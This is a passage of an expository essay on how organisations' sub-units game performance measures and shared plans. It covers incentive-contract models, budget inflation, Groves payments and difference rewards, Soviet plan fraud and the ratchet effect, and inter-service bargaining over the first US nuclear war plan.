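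Rules can substitute for bonuses. In another part of the paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom model an employer who can forbid an employee's private activities but cannot limit how much time they take. An office might, for example, ban personal phone calls altogether because nobody can enforce a limit of 2 per cent of the day. The harder it is to measure the employee's main work, the more activities the employer should forbid. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that rigid bureaucratic rules can be a sensible response to poor measurement, which supports Perrow's reluctance to treat every inflexible rule as goal displacement.

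### The angle between measure and value

It would help to know how bad a measure can be and still be worth using. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk. Gibbons's *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (2001) gives a version without risk that is simple enough to work through by hand.

An employee chooses two actions, a₁ and a₂. Apart from noise, they contribute y = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ to the organisation and p = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ to the performance measure. The organisation can't write an enforceable contract on y, so it pays a salary plus a bonus of b for each point of p. The actions cost the employee ½a₁² + ½a₂². The solution takes four steps:

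1. The employee raises each action until its cost matches the bonus, which gives a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂.
2. The surplus, meaning the value created minus the cost of effort, is b(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) − ½b²(g₁² + g₂²).
3. The surplus is greatest when b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²). If f and g are two arrows with the lengths |f| and |g|, this equals (|f| / |g|) × cos θ, where θ is the angle between them.
4. Substituting this bonus into the surplus gives ½|f|² cos² θ. If the organisation could pay for value directly, it would get ½|f|².

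The organisation therefore obtains a share cos² θ of the attainable surplus. It obtains 97 per cent at an angle of 10 degrees, 75 per cent at 30 degrees, half at 45 degrees and none at 90 degrees. As with spillovers, small errors do little harm, which may explain why so many crude measures work tolerably well.

Two different faults can produce the same angle. In the first, neglect, both actions are worth 1 but the measure covers only one of them. The angle is 45 degrees, and the best bonus is 1. The employee does the measured action properly and ignores the other, so the organisation gets half of what it could. In the second, only one action has value but both raise the score, because the other makes the figures look better than they should. The angle is again 45 degrees, but the best bonus is only ½, because half of the effort it induces is wasted. If the organisation pays 1 for each point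 because the valuable action is worth 1, the cost of the wasted effort cancels the entire surplus.

Gibbons cites an example of the second fault at the food company H.J. Heinz. Division managers received bonuses only if earnings had risen from the previous year. They delivered steady growth by adjusting the timing of shipments and paying for services in advance, at some cost to the company. The all-or-nothing bonus made this worse, since a manager just below the threshold could gain a lot from a small adjustment. A bonus that rises steadily with results gives managers less reason to shift results between years.

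A measure can correlate closely with value and still be a bad basis for pay. Gibbons, drawing on Baker, compares a division's accounting earnings with the firm's share price. The two are correlated because both rise and fall with the business cycle, but earnings reflect short-term actions while the share price also reflects long-term ones. A manager paid on earnings may neglect the long term without weakening the correlation much. A good choice of measure depends on which actions people will take to raise it, and because of Goodhart's law past data can't fully show what those will be.

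The calculation has two important weaknesses. It assumes that doing more of one action doesn't make the other harder, so it leaves out the competition for attention that is central to Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. It also requires someone to know f, the real value of each action, and an organisation that knew this precisely would have less need for an indirect measure. A manager can probably tell an angle of 10 degrees from one of 60, but not 30 from 40.

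### Better measures and different managers

The most direct remedy is a measure with a smaller angle. *Formal Measures in Informal Management* (Gibbons and Kaplan, 2015) considers an organisation that can pay for one. In the example where both actions are worth 1, reducing the angle from 45 to 30 degrees would raise the surplus from 0.5 to 0.75, so the organisation should pay up to 0.25. It could also add a second measure that covers what the first leaves out. This is one purpose of the balanced scorecard, a set of financial and non-financial measures that Kaplan developed with David Norton.

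Gibbons and Kaplan are more interested in how managers use such measures when no formula fixes the result. They suggest, more speculatively, that managers may get more from a scorecard they draw up themselves than from a technically better one that outsiders impose, because the managers have argued about what each item on their own is for. A head of Mobil's American marketing and refining business said that a competitor couldn't take his company's scorecard and make it work.

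Organisations can also rely on a supervisor's judgement. At Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer known for its piece rates, about half of a worker's pay was a bonus that depended on the supervisor's assessment of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. The supervisor can see some of what the piece rate leaves out. This works only if workers trust the supervisor to be fair, since they can't take a disappointing assessment to court.

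If an organisation has one well-measured goal and one badly measured goal, incentives will pull resources towards the well-measured one. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) argues that a bigger bonus for the badly measured goal would bring more gaming. An alternative is to choose a manager who cares unusually strongly about that goal. In *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) consider a company that wants profit, which it can measure fairly well, and social impact, which it can't. They show that the company may do best to appoint someone who cares about impact more than its investors do, and then give that person strong incentives for profit. The manager's concern for impact offsets the pull of the incentives towards profit.

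If they are right, what March and Simon called identification with sub-goals could be useful. A company that can measure output daily but accidents only rarely may need a safety department full of people who overrate safety. But the bias has to be about the right size, and a company that later improves its measure of safety will have managers whose bias is too strong.

### Competing requests for a shared budget

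Sub-units can also game a shared budget by requesting more than they need. Suppose two departments each need 60 and the planner has 90 to distribute in proportion to their requests. If both ask for 60, each gets 45. If one asks for 120 while the other asks for 60, the first gets 60 and the second gets 30. If both ask for 120, each gets 45 again.

The requests have no natural stopping point. If one department requests 120, the other has to request 240 to get the 60 it needs, and the first would then have to request 480. If the planner caps requests at 120, both departments request 120.

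Exaggeration looks harmless here because the departments have equal needs. Suppose instead that one needs 80 and the other 40. Honest requests would give them 60 and 30. If both ask for 120, each receives 45, so one department has 5 more than it can use while the other is 35 short. The planner can't tell from the requests which department needs more. The requests also total 240 when the true need is 120, so the planner might wrongly conclude that the organisation needs a far larger budget.

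A planner who suspects exaggeration can discount the requests. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes Richard Cyert and James March's 1963 observation that people in organisations bias the information they pass on and that the recipients adjust for it. If both departments request double what they need, 160 and 80, the requests remain in the right proportion and the planner can halve them. Exaggeration misleads the planner when it is uneven, or when a cap makes different needs look alike. A planner who halves every request will give too little to any department that told the truth, and that department will probably exaggerate next year.

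Requests can become inflated without anyone intending to mislead. In the beer distribution game, for example, players in a supply chain over-order because deliveries are slow. Annual plans can also lead to the ratchet effect.

Departments also spend time trying to persuade the planner. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) call the resulting losses influence costs. These include the time and effort people spend trying to sway a decision for private benefit, the bad decisions that follow when they succeed, and whatever the organisation gives up to restrain them. A finance director who refuses to meet department heads during the budget round will avoid some lobbying but may miss a good reason to change the budget.

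Milgrom and Roberts used this argument to answer the old economic question of why one huge firm shouldn't run everything, if its central management can leave divisions alone when they are doing well and intervene only when that would help. Their answer is that a head office with the power to intervene well can also intervene badly. Once people know that it could move money between divisions, they will put effort into getting more or protecting what they have, even if head office has good intentions.

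An organisation can limit its own discretion, for example by dividing a budget according to a fixed formula. This makes most sense when a decision matters greatly to the departments but little to the organisation as a whole, such as who gets the better offices. The 2019 essay by Gibbons describes a later model by Powell in which bureaucratic limits on communication and discretion are deliberate. When an organisation concentrates control, its members have more reason to influence whoever holds it, so the organisation needs more rules to restrain them.

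Leaving the departments to bargain among themselves has drawbacks too. Milgrom and Roberts describe a game in which two people each demand a share of one dollar. If the demands total a dollar or less, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. People usually settle on fifty cents each when the problem is this simple, but real negotiations seldom have such an obvious answer. In theory, even two rational people can both demand the whole dollar, since neither could do better by asking for less while the other demands all of it. They could waste none of the dollar, all of it, or any amount in between. A second seller competing for the same buyer removes nearly all of this waste, but a company normally has only one legal department and one payroll office.

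### Payments that make honesty worthwhile

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, looked for a payment that would give sub-unit managers a reason to tell the truth. He considered a conglomerate whose sub-units affect one another only through the head's decisions, such as how to divide a scarce resource. Each manager knows things about their own sub-unit that the head doesn't. Since the head's decisions depend on what managers report, a manager may gain by lying.

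Groves's solution pays each sub-unit's manager the sub-unit's own result plus the results that the head expects all the other sub-units to achieve under the chosen plan, minus a fixed charge. The manager's total reward is then the whole organisation's result minus that charge, so the manager wants the head to choose the best plan for the whole and can best bring this about by reporting truthfully.

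In a simple example, the head can give one machine to either of two departments. It would be worth 70 to department A and 50 to department B, and the head gives it to whichever reports the higher value. The example leaves out the fixed charge, which doesn't affect anyone's choice. If both tell the truth, A gets the machine and earns 70, and the head pays B 70, the value A reported. If B claims that the machine is worth 90, B gets it and earns 50, but its payment falls to zero because A now earns nothing, so the lie leaves B 20 worse off. If A understates the value at 40, B gets the machine and A receives a payment of 50 instead of earning 70. The head can calculate the payments from the reports alone.

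The head can make the scheme resemble an ordinary price by choosing a different fixed charge. *Incentive-based Decentralization* describes the general principle as charging people for what everyone else loses by their choice. Department A would get the machine, which is worth 70 to it, and pay the 50 that B loses by not having it. B would pay nothing. A Vickrey auction works the same way, with the highest bidder winning and paying the next-highest bid.

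Groves compared his scheme with profit sharing, which pays every manager a fraction of the organisation's total profit. Profit sharing also gives managers a reason to be honest and requires less information, but it makes each manager's pay depend on how well the others run their departments, whereas Groves's payments depend only on what the others report. According to *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard*, earlier work had shown that honesty is a manager's best choice under Groves's scheme whatever the others report, while under profit sharing it is the best choice if the others are honest too.

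These results assumed that managers don't mind effort. A manager who does mind it, and who gets a small fraction of the organisation's profit, may report truthfully and still do very little work. Groves also assumed that sub-units don't affect each other directly, so his theorem doesn't cover the two departments that delay each other in the workshop.

### Difference rewards

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who worked on systems of many learning agents, proposed the difference reward. A sub-unit's reward is the organisation's total performance minus what that total would have been without the sub-unit. This counts whatever the sub-unit contributes to others or takes from them, but not what would have happened anyway.

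In the workshop example, "without it" can mean that the department sends no jobs. The difference reward is then the department's own score, 10x − x², minus the 4x that the other department loses, or 6x − x². This rises at the rate 6 − 2x, which reaches zero at x = 3, the best choice for the company. The department earns 9 for sending three jobs but only 5 for sending five, although its old score would have risen from 21 to 25.

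Rewarding each department with a share of the company's total would also lead it to choose three jobs, but the difference reward works better when there are many departments. If a department cuts its jobs from five to three, the company gains 4. In a company with a hundred departments, nobody could pick out that gain from the weekly changes in the total caused by the other ninety-nine. A department that learns by trial and error would therefore learn much faster from the difference reward than from a share of the total.

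In this example the company could get the same result with a charge of 4 for each job. It doesn't need to set the charge exactly right, as these figures show:

| Charge per job | Jobs each department sends | Total for the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 18 |
| 6 | 2 | 16 |
| 8 | 1 | 10 |

A charge that is 50% too high or too low still recovers three-quarters of the loss, so even a rough estimate of what the delays cost is useful. But to correct the spillover, the company has to ask for information from the departments that suffer the delays, because their staff know most about them. Those departments can exaggerate the cost just as they exaggerate their budgets. If each department claims that a delay costs it 8, the company ends up no better off than with no charge at all.

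### Where these remedies fail

Groves's scheme assumes that each manager acts alone, so it is vulnerable to collusion. In the machine example, A could report a value of 170 instead of 70. A would still get the machine and the same reward, but B's payment would rise from 70 to 170. The two could agree beforehand to share the extra 100. Managers who meet regularly could arrange this, and the head would see only that A had reported a high value.

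A more basic problem with difference rewards is that the company never observes what the total would have been without a department, so someone has to estimate it. In a simulation, this takes an extra run for each sub-unit, which requires a lot of computation when there are many. A real company can't do these runs, and if a department vanished, colleagues elsewhere would take over some of its work. The department's apparent value would depend on how much they took over.

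Even a perfectly estimated difference reward can mislead someone who uses it to divide credit. Suppose a depot and a haulage team together produce 100, and each produces nothing without the other. Each has a difference reward of 100, so the company can't pay both in full from that 100. Now suppose either of two maintenance crews could handle all the work alone and save the company 100. Removing one changes nothing, so each has a difference reward of zero, but a manager who closed both crews because of their scores would lose the whole 100. The difference reward is a good guide to what a sub-unit should do next while the others carry on, but a poor basis for dividing credit. Researchers who train groups of learning agents call the general difficulty the credit assignment problem.

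The most serious limit of both Groves's payments and difference rewards is that they make sub-units serve whatever total the organisation has written down. If that total leaves out customers' safety, every department will have a strong reason to help the others neglect it. Before these schemes were introduced, a stubborn department with its own priorities might have got in the way. Groves states that the goal in his model represents the preferences of the organisation's head, which avoids the question of whether the head is right. An organisation should therefore be more confident in its overall measure before aligning every department with it than when departments pursue different goals.

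### When partial goals help an organisation search

All these models assume that the sub-units know what each choice will bring. Real organisations often have to find out by trial and error, and a partial goal can then be an advantage. In *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (2009), whose title plays on Kerr's, Sendil Ethiraj and Daniel Levinthal simulated organisations whose members make interdependent choices and face several performance goals. Members who tried to satisfy all the goals tended to get stuck, because they could seldom find a change that improved everything. Organisations often did better when members pursued only some of the goals, or when different members pursued different ones.

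A change that is equally likely to help or hurt each of five unrelated goals has only a 1 in 32 chance of helping all five. An organisation that requires every change to help all five will reject nearly every proposal, including many that would have led to something better.

Local goals can also lead an organisation to a better result through a temporary loss that it would otherwise avoid. Suppose two departments use an old design and each scores 5. If the first department adopts a new design alone, it scores 6 but the second drops to 2, so the total falls from 10 to 8. If the second adopts it alone, its own score falls to 3 and the first stays at 5. When both use the new design, they score 6 and 9, for a total of 15. Departments that judge each step by the total will stay at 10, because any first move lowers it. If each department looks only at its own score, the first will switch to gain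 a point, and the second will then switch to raise its score from 2 to 9.

The selfish first move is useful only because nobody can see all four combinations. Anyone who could would choose the one that totals 15 straight away. If the second department scored 3 with the new design instead of 9, it would still switch, and the organisation would end up with a total of 9, less than it started with. Letting departments follow their own goals is therefore safest where the organisation can check the total afterwards and return to the old design if the total has fallen.

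## Soviet factories and the central plan

An organisation can safely let its parts follow their own goals if it can check the total afterwards. Soviet planners seldom could, because the factories and ministries they wanted to check also supplied the figures, received materials through the plan and earned bonuses for fulfilling it. This makes the Soviet economy the clearest civilian case of sub-units gaming one shared plan.

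### How a factory got its target

The Politburo, the small committee that led the Communist Party, set the overall priorities. Planners turned these priorities into quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories, farms and offices (Harrison, 2011, *Forging Success*). Industrial quotas were usually set in rubles at fixed prices, while quotas for food and timber were set by weight or volume.

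Gosplan, the state planning commission, could not work out for itself what each factory could make. In the early 1930s its most comprehensive calculations covered only 30 raw materials, eight energy sources and four types of machinery. For anything more detailed it relied on the ministries and their factories. In *Allocation under Dictatorship*, a survey of research in Stalin-era archives, Gregory and Harrison (2005) report that ministries often proposed modest targets to Gosplan while quietly setting tougher ones for their own factories. The ministries also sent in their proposals at the last minute and withheld information on grounds of national security.

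A director who missed the monthly target by even one per cent lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary, and in some cases up to 200 per cent. Because the bonus was all-or-nothing, small adjustments to the figures were very profitable, as they were for the managers at Heinz.

Stalin understood the problem and tried to separate the roles, making ministers responsible for production and Gosplan responsible only for telling him the truth about it. But people's loyalties changed when their jobs did. Sergo Ordzhonikidze led the campaign against disloyal managers as head of the party's control commission, but defended them ardently once he became minister of heavy industry. March and Simon's theory of sub-goals would predict this.

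### Hidden reserves and end-of-month rushes

*Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), by the economist Joseph Berliner, is the classic account of how managers coped with the plan. It is based on published Soviet materials and the seven months he spent among former Soviet citizens living in Germany as displaced persons. The managers in his account hid capacity and hoarded workers and materials. They rushed to meet the quota at the end of each period, a habit called "storming", and preferred products that were easy to make over those that customers needed. They employed agents, known as *tolkachi* or pushers, who used personal connections to get supplies.

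A hidden reserve protected a factory if deliveries failed to arrive or superiors suddenly raised the quota. The manager had to keep it secret because planners who knew about it would have put it to use. The Marxist writer Tony Cliff quotes Berliner's observation that factories faced no strong cost deterrent to holding reserves, such as an interest charge.

Party investigators later documented some of these reserves. A textile factory near Vladimir met its plan in 1952 with equipment that the plan did not allow for, and a cotton farm in Uzbekistan overstated its yields in 1958 by leaving land out of its reported acreage.

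Managers could also count the following month's output towards the current month's plan. Tank factory no. 255 in Cheliabinsk told Moscow on 31 August 1943 that it had fulfilled its August plan, but it did not complete that plan until 15 September. By the end of September it still had 44 per cent of that month's plan to make. The provincial party secretary knew this and told the director to catch up quietly. On 2 October the factory reported 100.3 per cent fulfilment, and soon afterwards it won third prize in a national competition. Its workers, who knew the truth, began to grumble, and Harrison thinks this probably exposed the scheme.

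### The giant nail and the unfinished flats

The measure also influenced what a factory made. A target in tons favours heavy products, a target in units favours small ones, and a target in rubles favours expensive materials. The economist Alec Nove discussed the problem of such "success indicators" in a 1957 article. The best-known illustration, a nail factory that meets its target in tons by making one giant nail, comes from satire and does not describe a real factory.

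The joke also leaves out the buyer, who would not have signed for a giant nail. A real manager needed goods that a customer would accept, or at least couldn't easily refuse. Harrison (2016), in *pripiski (plan fraud)*, describes "quality shading", in which a factory met its quota with inferior materials or workmanship. Buyers accepted these goods because they couldn't prove the fault or feared worse treatment next time.

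In one documented case, builders in Cheliabinsk completed more than half of the annual construction plan in December in 1958, 1959 and 1960. In the last days of 1960, city leaders accepted as complete 36 apartment blocks that lacked floors, plastering, water supplies, drainage and heating, and some had no roofs. Repairs to the housing added in 1958 cost 16 million rubles.

The largest frauds were in farming, and they needed several offices to cooperate. In December 1958 one district of Kalinin province was about to miss its target of 38.4 tons of dairy products. Local officials told a dozen farm managers to pool their cash and send agents to buy dairy products from shops and depots in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms then sold about 1½ tons of these to the state as new supplies. The farms lost money because they bought at retail prices and sold at the lower state price, and households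 in the towns lost butter. The case meets the four-part test for goal displacement unusually well, because the officials met a quota intended to feed people by taking food out of shops.

A region can meet its meat target by buying from its neighbours, but not if every region does the same. In 1959 and 1960 the province of Riazan led a national campaign to match American meat consumption, and its party leader made promises that other regions copied. The regions slaughtered breeding stock and horses, counted future deliveries as already made and sold the same meat repeatedly across provincial borders. As more regions joined in, each had fewer neighbours with meat to spare. The fraud became a public scandal in January 1961, and the Riazan leader shot himself.

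### The ratchet effect

Managers had another reason to hide capacity. Planners used this year's output to set next year's target. Suppose a factory can make 100 units a year and its target is 80. It earns a bonus of 1 for each unit above the target, and the planner sets each new target at the previous year's output.

1. In the first year the factory makes 100 and earns 20.
2. The planner raises the target to 100.
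3. The factory makes 100 in each of the next four years and earns nothing more.
4. If it had made 84, 88, 92, 96 and 100 instead, it would have earned 4 every year, which also comes to 20.

The factory earns the same total for less work by holding back, while the economy gets 460 units over the five years instead of 500. A manager who wants the money immediately may still prefer to make 100 at once, but one who dislikes the extra effort, or fears a target of 100 in a year when supplies fail, will hold back.

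Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled an enterprise's choice between a higher reward now and less ambitious targets later. The model covers many periods, with uncertain results and an explicit rule for how planners revise the target. In an earlier article, he had pointed out that an impossibly high target can worsen performance, because a factory that is going to miss it anyway may be tempted to miss it badly to get an easier target next time.

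But a target that rises after a good year doesn't prove that anyone is holding back. *The Ratchet Effect*, which used nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that companies raised targets after good performance, but that managers found the new targets easier. The study therefore rejected the ratchet hypothesis. This pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in a laboratory labour market without competition, and almost none once competition was introduced. A Soviet factory had no other planner to work for, and its planner rarely kept commitments, so the ratchet was probably much stronger there than in most modern companies.

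### A bonus for declaring the truth

A Soviet reform that began in 1971 tried to make modest targets unprofitable. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), set out how it worked. The planner first proposes a target and a base bonus, and the factory then declares a target of its own. Three rates determine what it receives:

- β for each unit by which the declared target exceeds the planner's
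- α for each unit of output above the declared target
- γ, as a penalty, for each unit of output below the declared target

The scheme works if α < β < γ. Suppose the rates are α = 0.2, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.6, the base bonus is zero, the planner proposes 80 and the factory knows it will make 100.

| Declared target | Bonus for the declaration | Adjustment for the result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | +4 | 4 |
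| 100 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 120 | 16 | −12 | 4 |

A factory that declares too little earns 0.2 for each unit above its declaration, when it could have earned 0.4 by declaring that unit. If it declares too much, it gains 0.4 for each extra unit declared but loses 0.6 when it fails to produce that unit. The factory therefore earns the most by declaring truthfully. Unlike Groves's payments, the scheme needs no reports from other sub-units.

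When output is uncertain, the factory's best choice is to declare a target that it has a probability of (γ − β) / (γ − α) of meeting. With these rates, that probability is one half. If the planner raised γ, the penalty rate for a shortfall, to 1, the probability would rise to three-quarters, so the factory would declare a lower target. Weitzman suggested a high penalty for raw materials and basic components, because shortages of these spread through the rest of the economy. He saw no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the rates.

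The ratchet can undo all this if the planner's proposal each year is again the previous year's output. A factory that declares and makes 100 at once earns 8 in the first year and nothing afterwards. One that declares and makes 84, 88, 92, 96 and 100 in successive years earns 1.6 a year, or 8 in all. Its declarations are all true, because it makes exactly what it said it would, but it has still hidden how much it could make.

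The reform's designers meant to prevent this by fixing the proposed targets and the rates for five years. If the planners keep them fixed, a factory that makes 100 earns 8 every year, and Weitzman thought this would make the problem considerably less acute. But if the next five-year plan starts from output in the fifth year, a factory that declares and makes only 80 that year loses 8, then gains 8 in each of the following five years. It was also doubtful that the planners would leave the targets and rates alone. The instructions contained vague provisions for changing targets in extraordinary situations, and the authorities had sometimes adjusted earlier schemes to even out bonuses between factories.

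### Did breaking the rules keep factories running?

Managers could reasonably reply that nobody could have obeyed the plan. In the ministries' archives, researchers have found only one finalised annual plan, for light industry in 1939. The others were all drafts, which almost any superior could change. At a meeting in December 1946, the minister of the aviation industry said it was better to have one plan than to change it twenty times. Cliff mentions an oil machinery plant in Grozny whose monthly and quarterly plans changed ten times.

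Planning mistakes were so frequent that factories often had to make unauthorised trades to carry out their orders, including barter for a suitcase of cigarettes. Gregory and Harrison conclude that such trades broke the dictatorship's principles but limited the damage from its extreme centralisation.

Their most serious example is the famine of 1932–33. The party leader in Ukraine, unlike other regional leaders, did not fight for a lower grain collection target, and millions of people starved. A leader who had argued selfishly for his own region would have done far less harm. Arguing for a sub-unit's interests can be the only way to tell the centre that its plan is disastrous.

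The argument for informal practices is much stronger for trading than for hoarding. Trading can move spare steel to a factory that needs it, while hoarding keeps the steel idle and makes it scarcer for everyone else, which gives other factories a reason to hoard too. Cliff makes a similar point about factories that inflated their requests for supplies or made their own bolts and screws. Trading and hoarding are hard to separate, though, because managers often traded from their hidden stocks. Informal practices probably helped, compared with following a faulty plan to the letter. They were wasteful compared with a plan based on honest figures, but no single factory could bring about such a plan by being honest.

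### What the archives confirmed and corrected

Émigrés were imperfect witnesses. Soviet authorities let only low-level staff emigrate, and many of the émigrés researchers interviewed knew of frauds only second-hand. Berliner's displaced persons had left in different circumstances, but they did not want to go home and may have remembered the system at its worst. The Soviet press was no more reliable, because censors chose which cases it could report.

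Harrison used the records of 59 trials from 1946–47 and 88 party investigations of cases between 1943 and 1962. They confirm that managers borrowed output from the next month, and that buyers and local party officials helped to hide shortfalls. Few of the cases involve hidden reserves, possibly because hiding them needed no outside help and usually worked.

The émigrés described falsification as common but small. In the archives, the average fraud concealed a shortfall of 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the party investigations. These figures don't refute the émigrés' account, because officials probably picked out the more serious cases, and only ten of the trial summaries give a percentage. Harrison infers that a vast number of petty frauds went unrecorded.

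The archives are stronger evidence against Nove's "law of equal cheating". Nove argued in 1956 that managers probably cheated about as much in one year as in another, so official figures might overstate output without exaggerating its growth. But the party's cases cluster during the war, near the end of Stalin's rule and in 1960. A crackdown could produce the same pattern, but it would also bring in smaller offences and lower the average loss per case. The average loss rose when there were more cases, so Harrison concludes that cheating itself had increased. With fewer than five cases a year, the size of these changes is uncertain, but economists can no longer assume that the errors cancel out when they calculate Soviet growth.

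## Military services, war plans and force budgets

Only a nuclear war could have really tested American estimates of how many bombers would reach their targets, whereas Soviet planners could, with some effort, find out how many tanks a factory had built. The services that supplied the American estimates also owned the weapons and competed for money to buy more. This made the nuclear war plan unusually easy for a service to distort in its own favour, but the lack of a test also makes it hard to prove that any service did so.

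### What services want

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, challenged the habit of explaining a state's actions as the choices of a single rational actor. In his organisational model, government action is the output of large organisations that follow standard procedures. Soviet troops, for example, laid out their missile sites in Cuba much as they did at home, which helped American analysts recognise the sites from the air. In his bureaucratic model, government action results from bargaining among officials, whose views depend partly on the jobs they hold.

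Routine and bargaining could each distort a war plan. Officials following a routine may keep applying a standard after everyone has forgotten the reason for it, while those who bargain may agree on a plan that gives every service something but that no service would have chosen alone.

Two books published in 1984 examined the services' own preferences. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Barry Posen argued that military organisations should tend to favour offensive doctrines, because an attacking army can follow its own plan instead of reacting to the enemy's, usually needs larger forces, and is harder for civilians to supervise. In *The Ideology of the Offensive*, Jack Snyder studied the French, German and Russian war plans of 1914. Russian planners disagreed about whether to concentrate on Germany or Austria-Hungary, and compromised by attacking both with too little strength.

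Posen studied France, Britain and Germany between the world wars and concluded that external threats explained their military doctrines somewhat better than organisational interests did. As war approached, British politicians pushed the Royal Air Force to invest in fighters, although many of its leaders preferred bombers. In *Imagining War* (1997), Elizabeth Kier doubted that armies naturally prefer the offensive. When French politicians cut conscription to one year in 1928, the army's officers concluded that one-year conscripts could only defend. Kier argued that the army's culture led them to this conclusion, and that the short term of service didn't require it.

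A service that asks for more bombers may want a bigger budget, face a growing enemy or sincerely believe in bombing, and the request looks much the same in each case.

### Separate plans and the dispute over Polaris

Glenn Kent, a colonel on the Air Force staff in the late 1950s, gives a participant's account in *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008) of how the United States came to have one nuclear war plan. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the Air Force's long-range bombers, had its own plan for attacking the Soviet Union. The Navy's Atlantic commander and NATO each had another, and nobody coordinated them well. Planners knew that their targets overlapped, and SAC's *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) has a heading for "Duplicated Targets".

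A good deal of money depended on which service got the nuclear mission. According to *The End of Overkill?* (Friedman, Preble and Fay, 2013), the Air Force's share of the military budget rose from 33 to 45 per cent between 1954 and 1960, while the combined share of the Army and Navy fell from 65 to 51 per cent. The Navy's best chance of recovering was Polaris, a missile that submarines could launch underwater. To go with it, naval leaders developed the doctrine of finite deterrence, which held that the country needed only the smallest force that could certainly survive an attack and retaliate. One admiral wrote privately that missiles at sea should replace Strategic Air Command's forces "in substantial measure".

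The Air Force responded by proposing that SAC take command of the Polaris submarines. Kent's superior told him that the service had to win this fight. Kent advised dropping the demand, because the other services would never accept it, and asking instead for a joint staff to write one integrated plan. The staff would work at SAC's headquarters in Omaha, led by SAC's commander with an admiral as his deputy. The Army and Navy saw this proposal as an attempt to gain control by other means. Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, supported the proposal, and in 1960 a trial staff produced the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP.

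The case for a single plan was strong. Kent argues that separate plans would have wasted weapons and caused confusion in a crisis, and the Navy could hardly deny that someone had to prevent two forces from attacking the same place unnecessarily. But the arrangement also placed the planning at the headquarters of the organisation with the most to gain from a large target list.

### How the first plan won approval

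The services disagreed about almost everything that would determine the plan's results, and each was sceptical mainly about the others' claims. The Air Force wanted the plan to allow for bad weather that might ground the Navy's carrier aircraft. The Army and Navy thought that SAC overestimated how many of its bombers would survive a Soviet attack and get past the air defences. They also thought SAC overestimated how well Soviet factories could withstand an explosion, and feared that this would make the country seem to need more weapons than it did.

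Kent got around these disputes by proposing that the plan only assign existing weapons to aim points. He left as separate questions whether the attack would succeed and whether the United States had enough weapons. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, then asked the Army and Navy representatives for changes to the assignments and accepted all of them.

When the chiefs met Gates in Omaha on 18 December 1960, they argued about weather and air defences until just before lunch. Power then said that nobody disagreed about the assignments. Gates got an admiral to admit that Power had made all five changes the Navy had requested, and said the chiefs should approve the plan that day. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, objected that nobody had formally submitted it to them. Gates gave them until nine the next morning and said that if they split, he would side with whoever voted for approval.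 The chiefs voted unanimously to approve the plan.

Kent's clever distinction holds only up to a point. Planners can make the best use of the weapons they have without deciding whether they need more, but they must still estimate how likely each weapon is to arrive, because this affects which targets it suits and how many other weapons should back it up. The chiefs therefore approved a plan that depended on estimates they still disputed.

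The memoir is valuable because Kent is so candid about the manoeuvre. But he was on the winning side, the Air Force sponsored the book, and RAND, the research organisation that published it, praises him in the preface for "outflanking the leadership of the Navy". Kent writes that planners rarely assigned more than one weapon to the same aim point. This is hard to reconcile with *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004), which gives figures of 1,706 weapons for 725 targets, an average of more than two each.

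### From damage criteria to force requirements

A damage criterion states how confident planners must be of destroying a target. It sounds like a technical detail, but it largely determines how many weapons a target list requires. If one weapon succeeds with probability p, and weapons succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n weapons succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is 0.7, one weapon gives a probability of 0.70, two give 0.91 and three give 0.973. A criterion of 0.90 therefore takes two weapons and a criterion of 0.97 takes three. The number also depends heavily on p:

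| Chance that one weapon succeeds | Weapons needed for 0.90 | Weapons needed for 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 |

Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) is the most important archival study of the period. According to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), his evidence suggests that the joint staff sought assurances as high as 97 per cent for the first 200 aim points. If each weapon had a 0.7 chance of success, raising the criterion from 0.90 to 0.97 for 200 targets would increase the requirement from 400 weapons to 600. The planners could expect to destroy 182 of the targets with 400 weapons and about 195 with 600, a gain of about 13. If they aimed the extra 200 weapons at 200 other targets, they could expect to destroy 140 of those.

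Under a fixed criterion, a lower estimate of a weapon's effectiveness can also become a reason to buy more of it. If SAC had accepted that fewer bombers would get through and lowered its estimate from 0.7 to 0.5, it would have needed 800 weapons instead of 400 to meet the 0.90 criterion. The Army and Navy's scepticism could therefore have increased the total requirement, though it might also have persuaded Gates to buy something other than bombers.

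The calculation overstates the value of extra weapons when several can fail for the same reason. If an unexpected air defence stops the first two bombers, it will probably stop the third as well. Planners can also underestimate what a weapon will do if they leave out some of the damage. Lynn Eden found that Air Force planners went on thinking mainly about blast (*It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, Burr, 2004). A planner who ignores fire will sometimes send a second weapon to destroy a factory that the first would have burned down. This looks more like Allison's organisational routine, or Kier's military culture, than a scheme to get more bombs.

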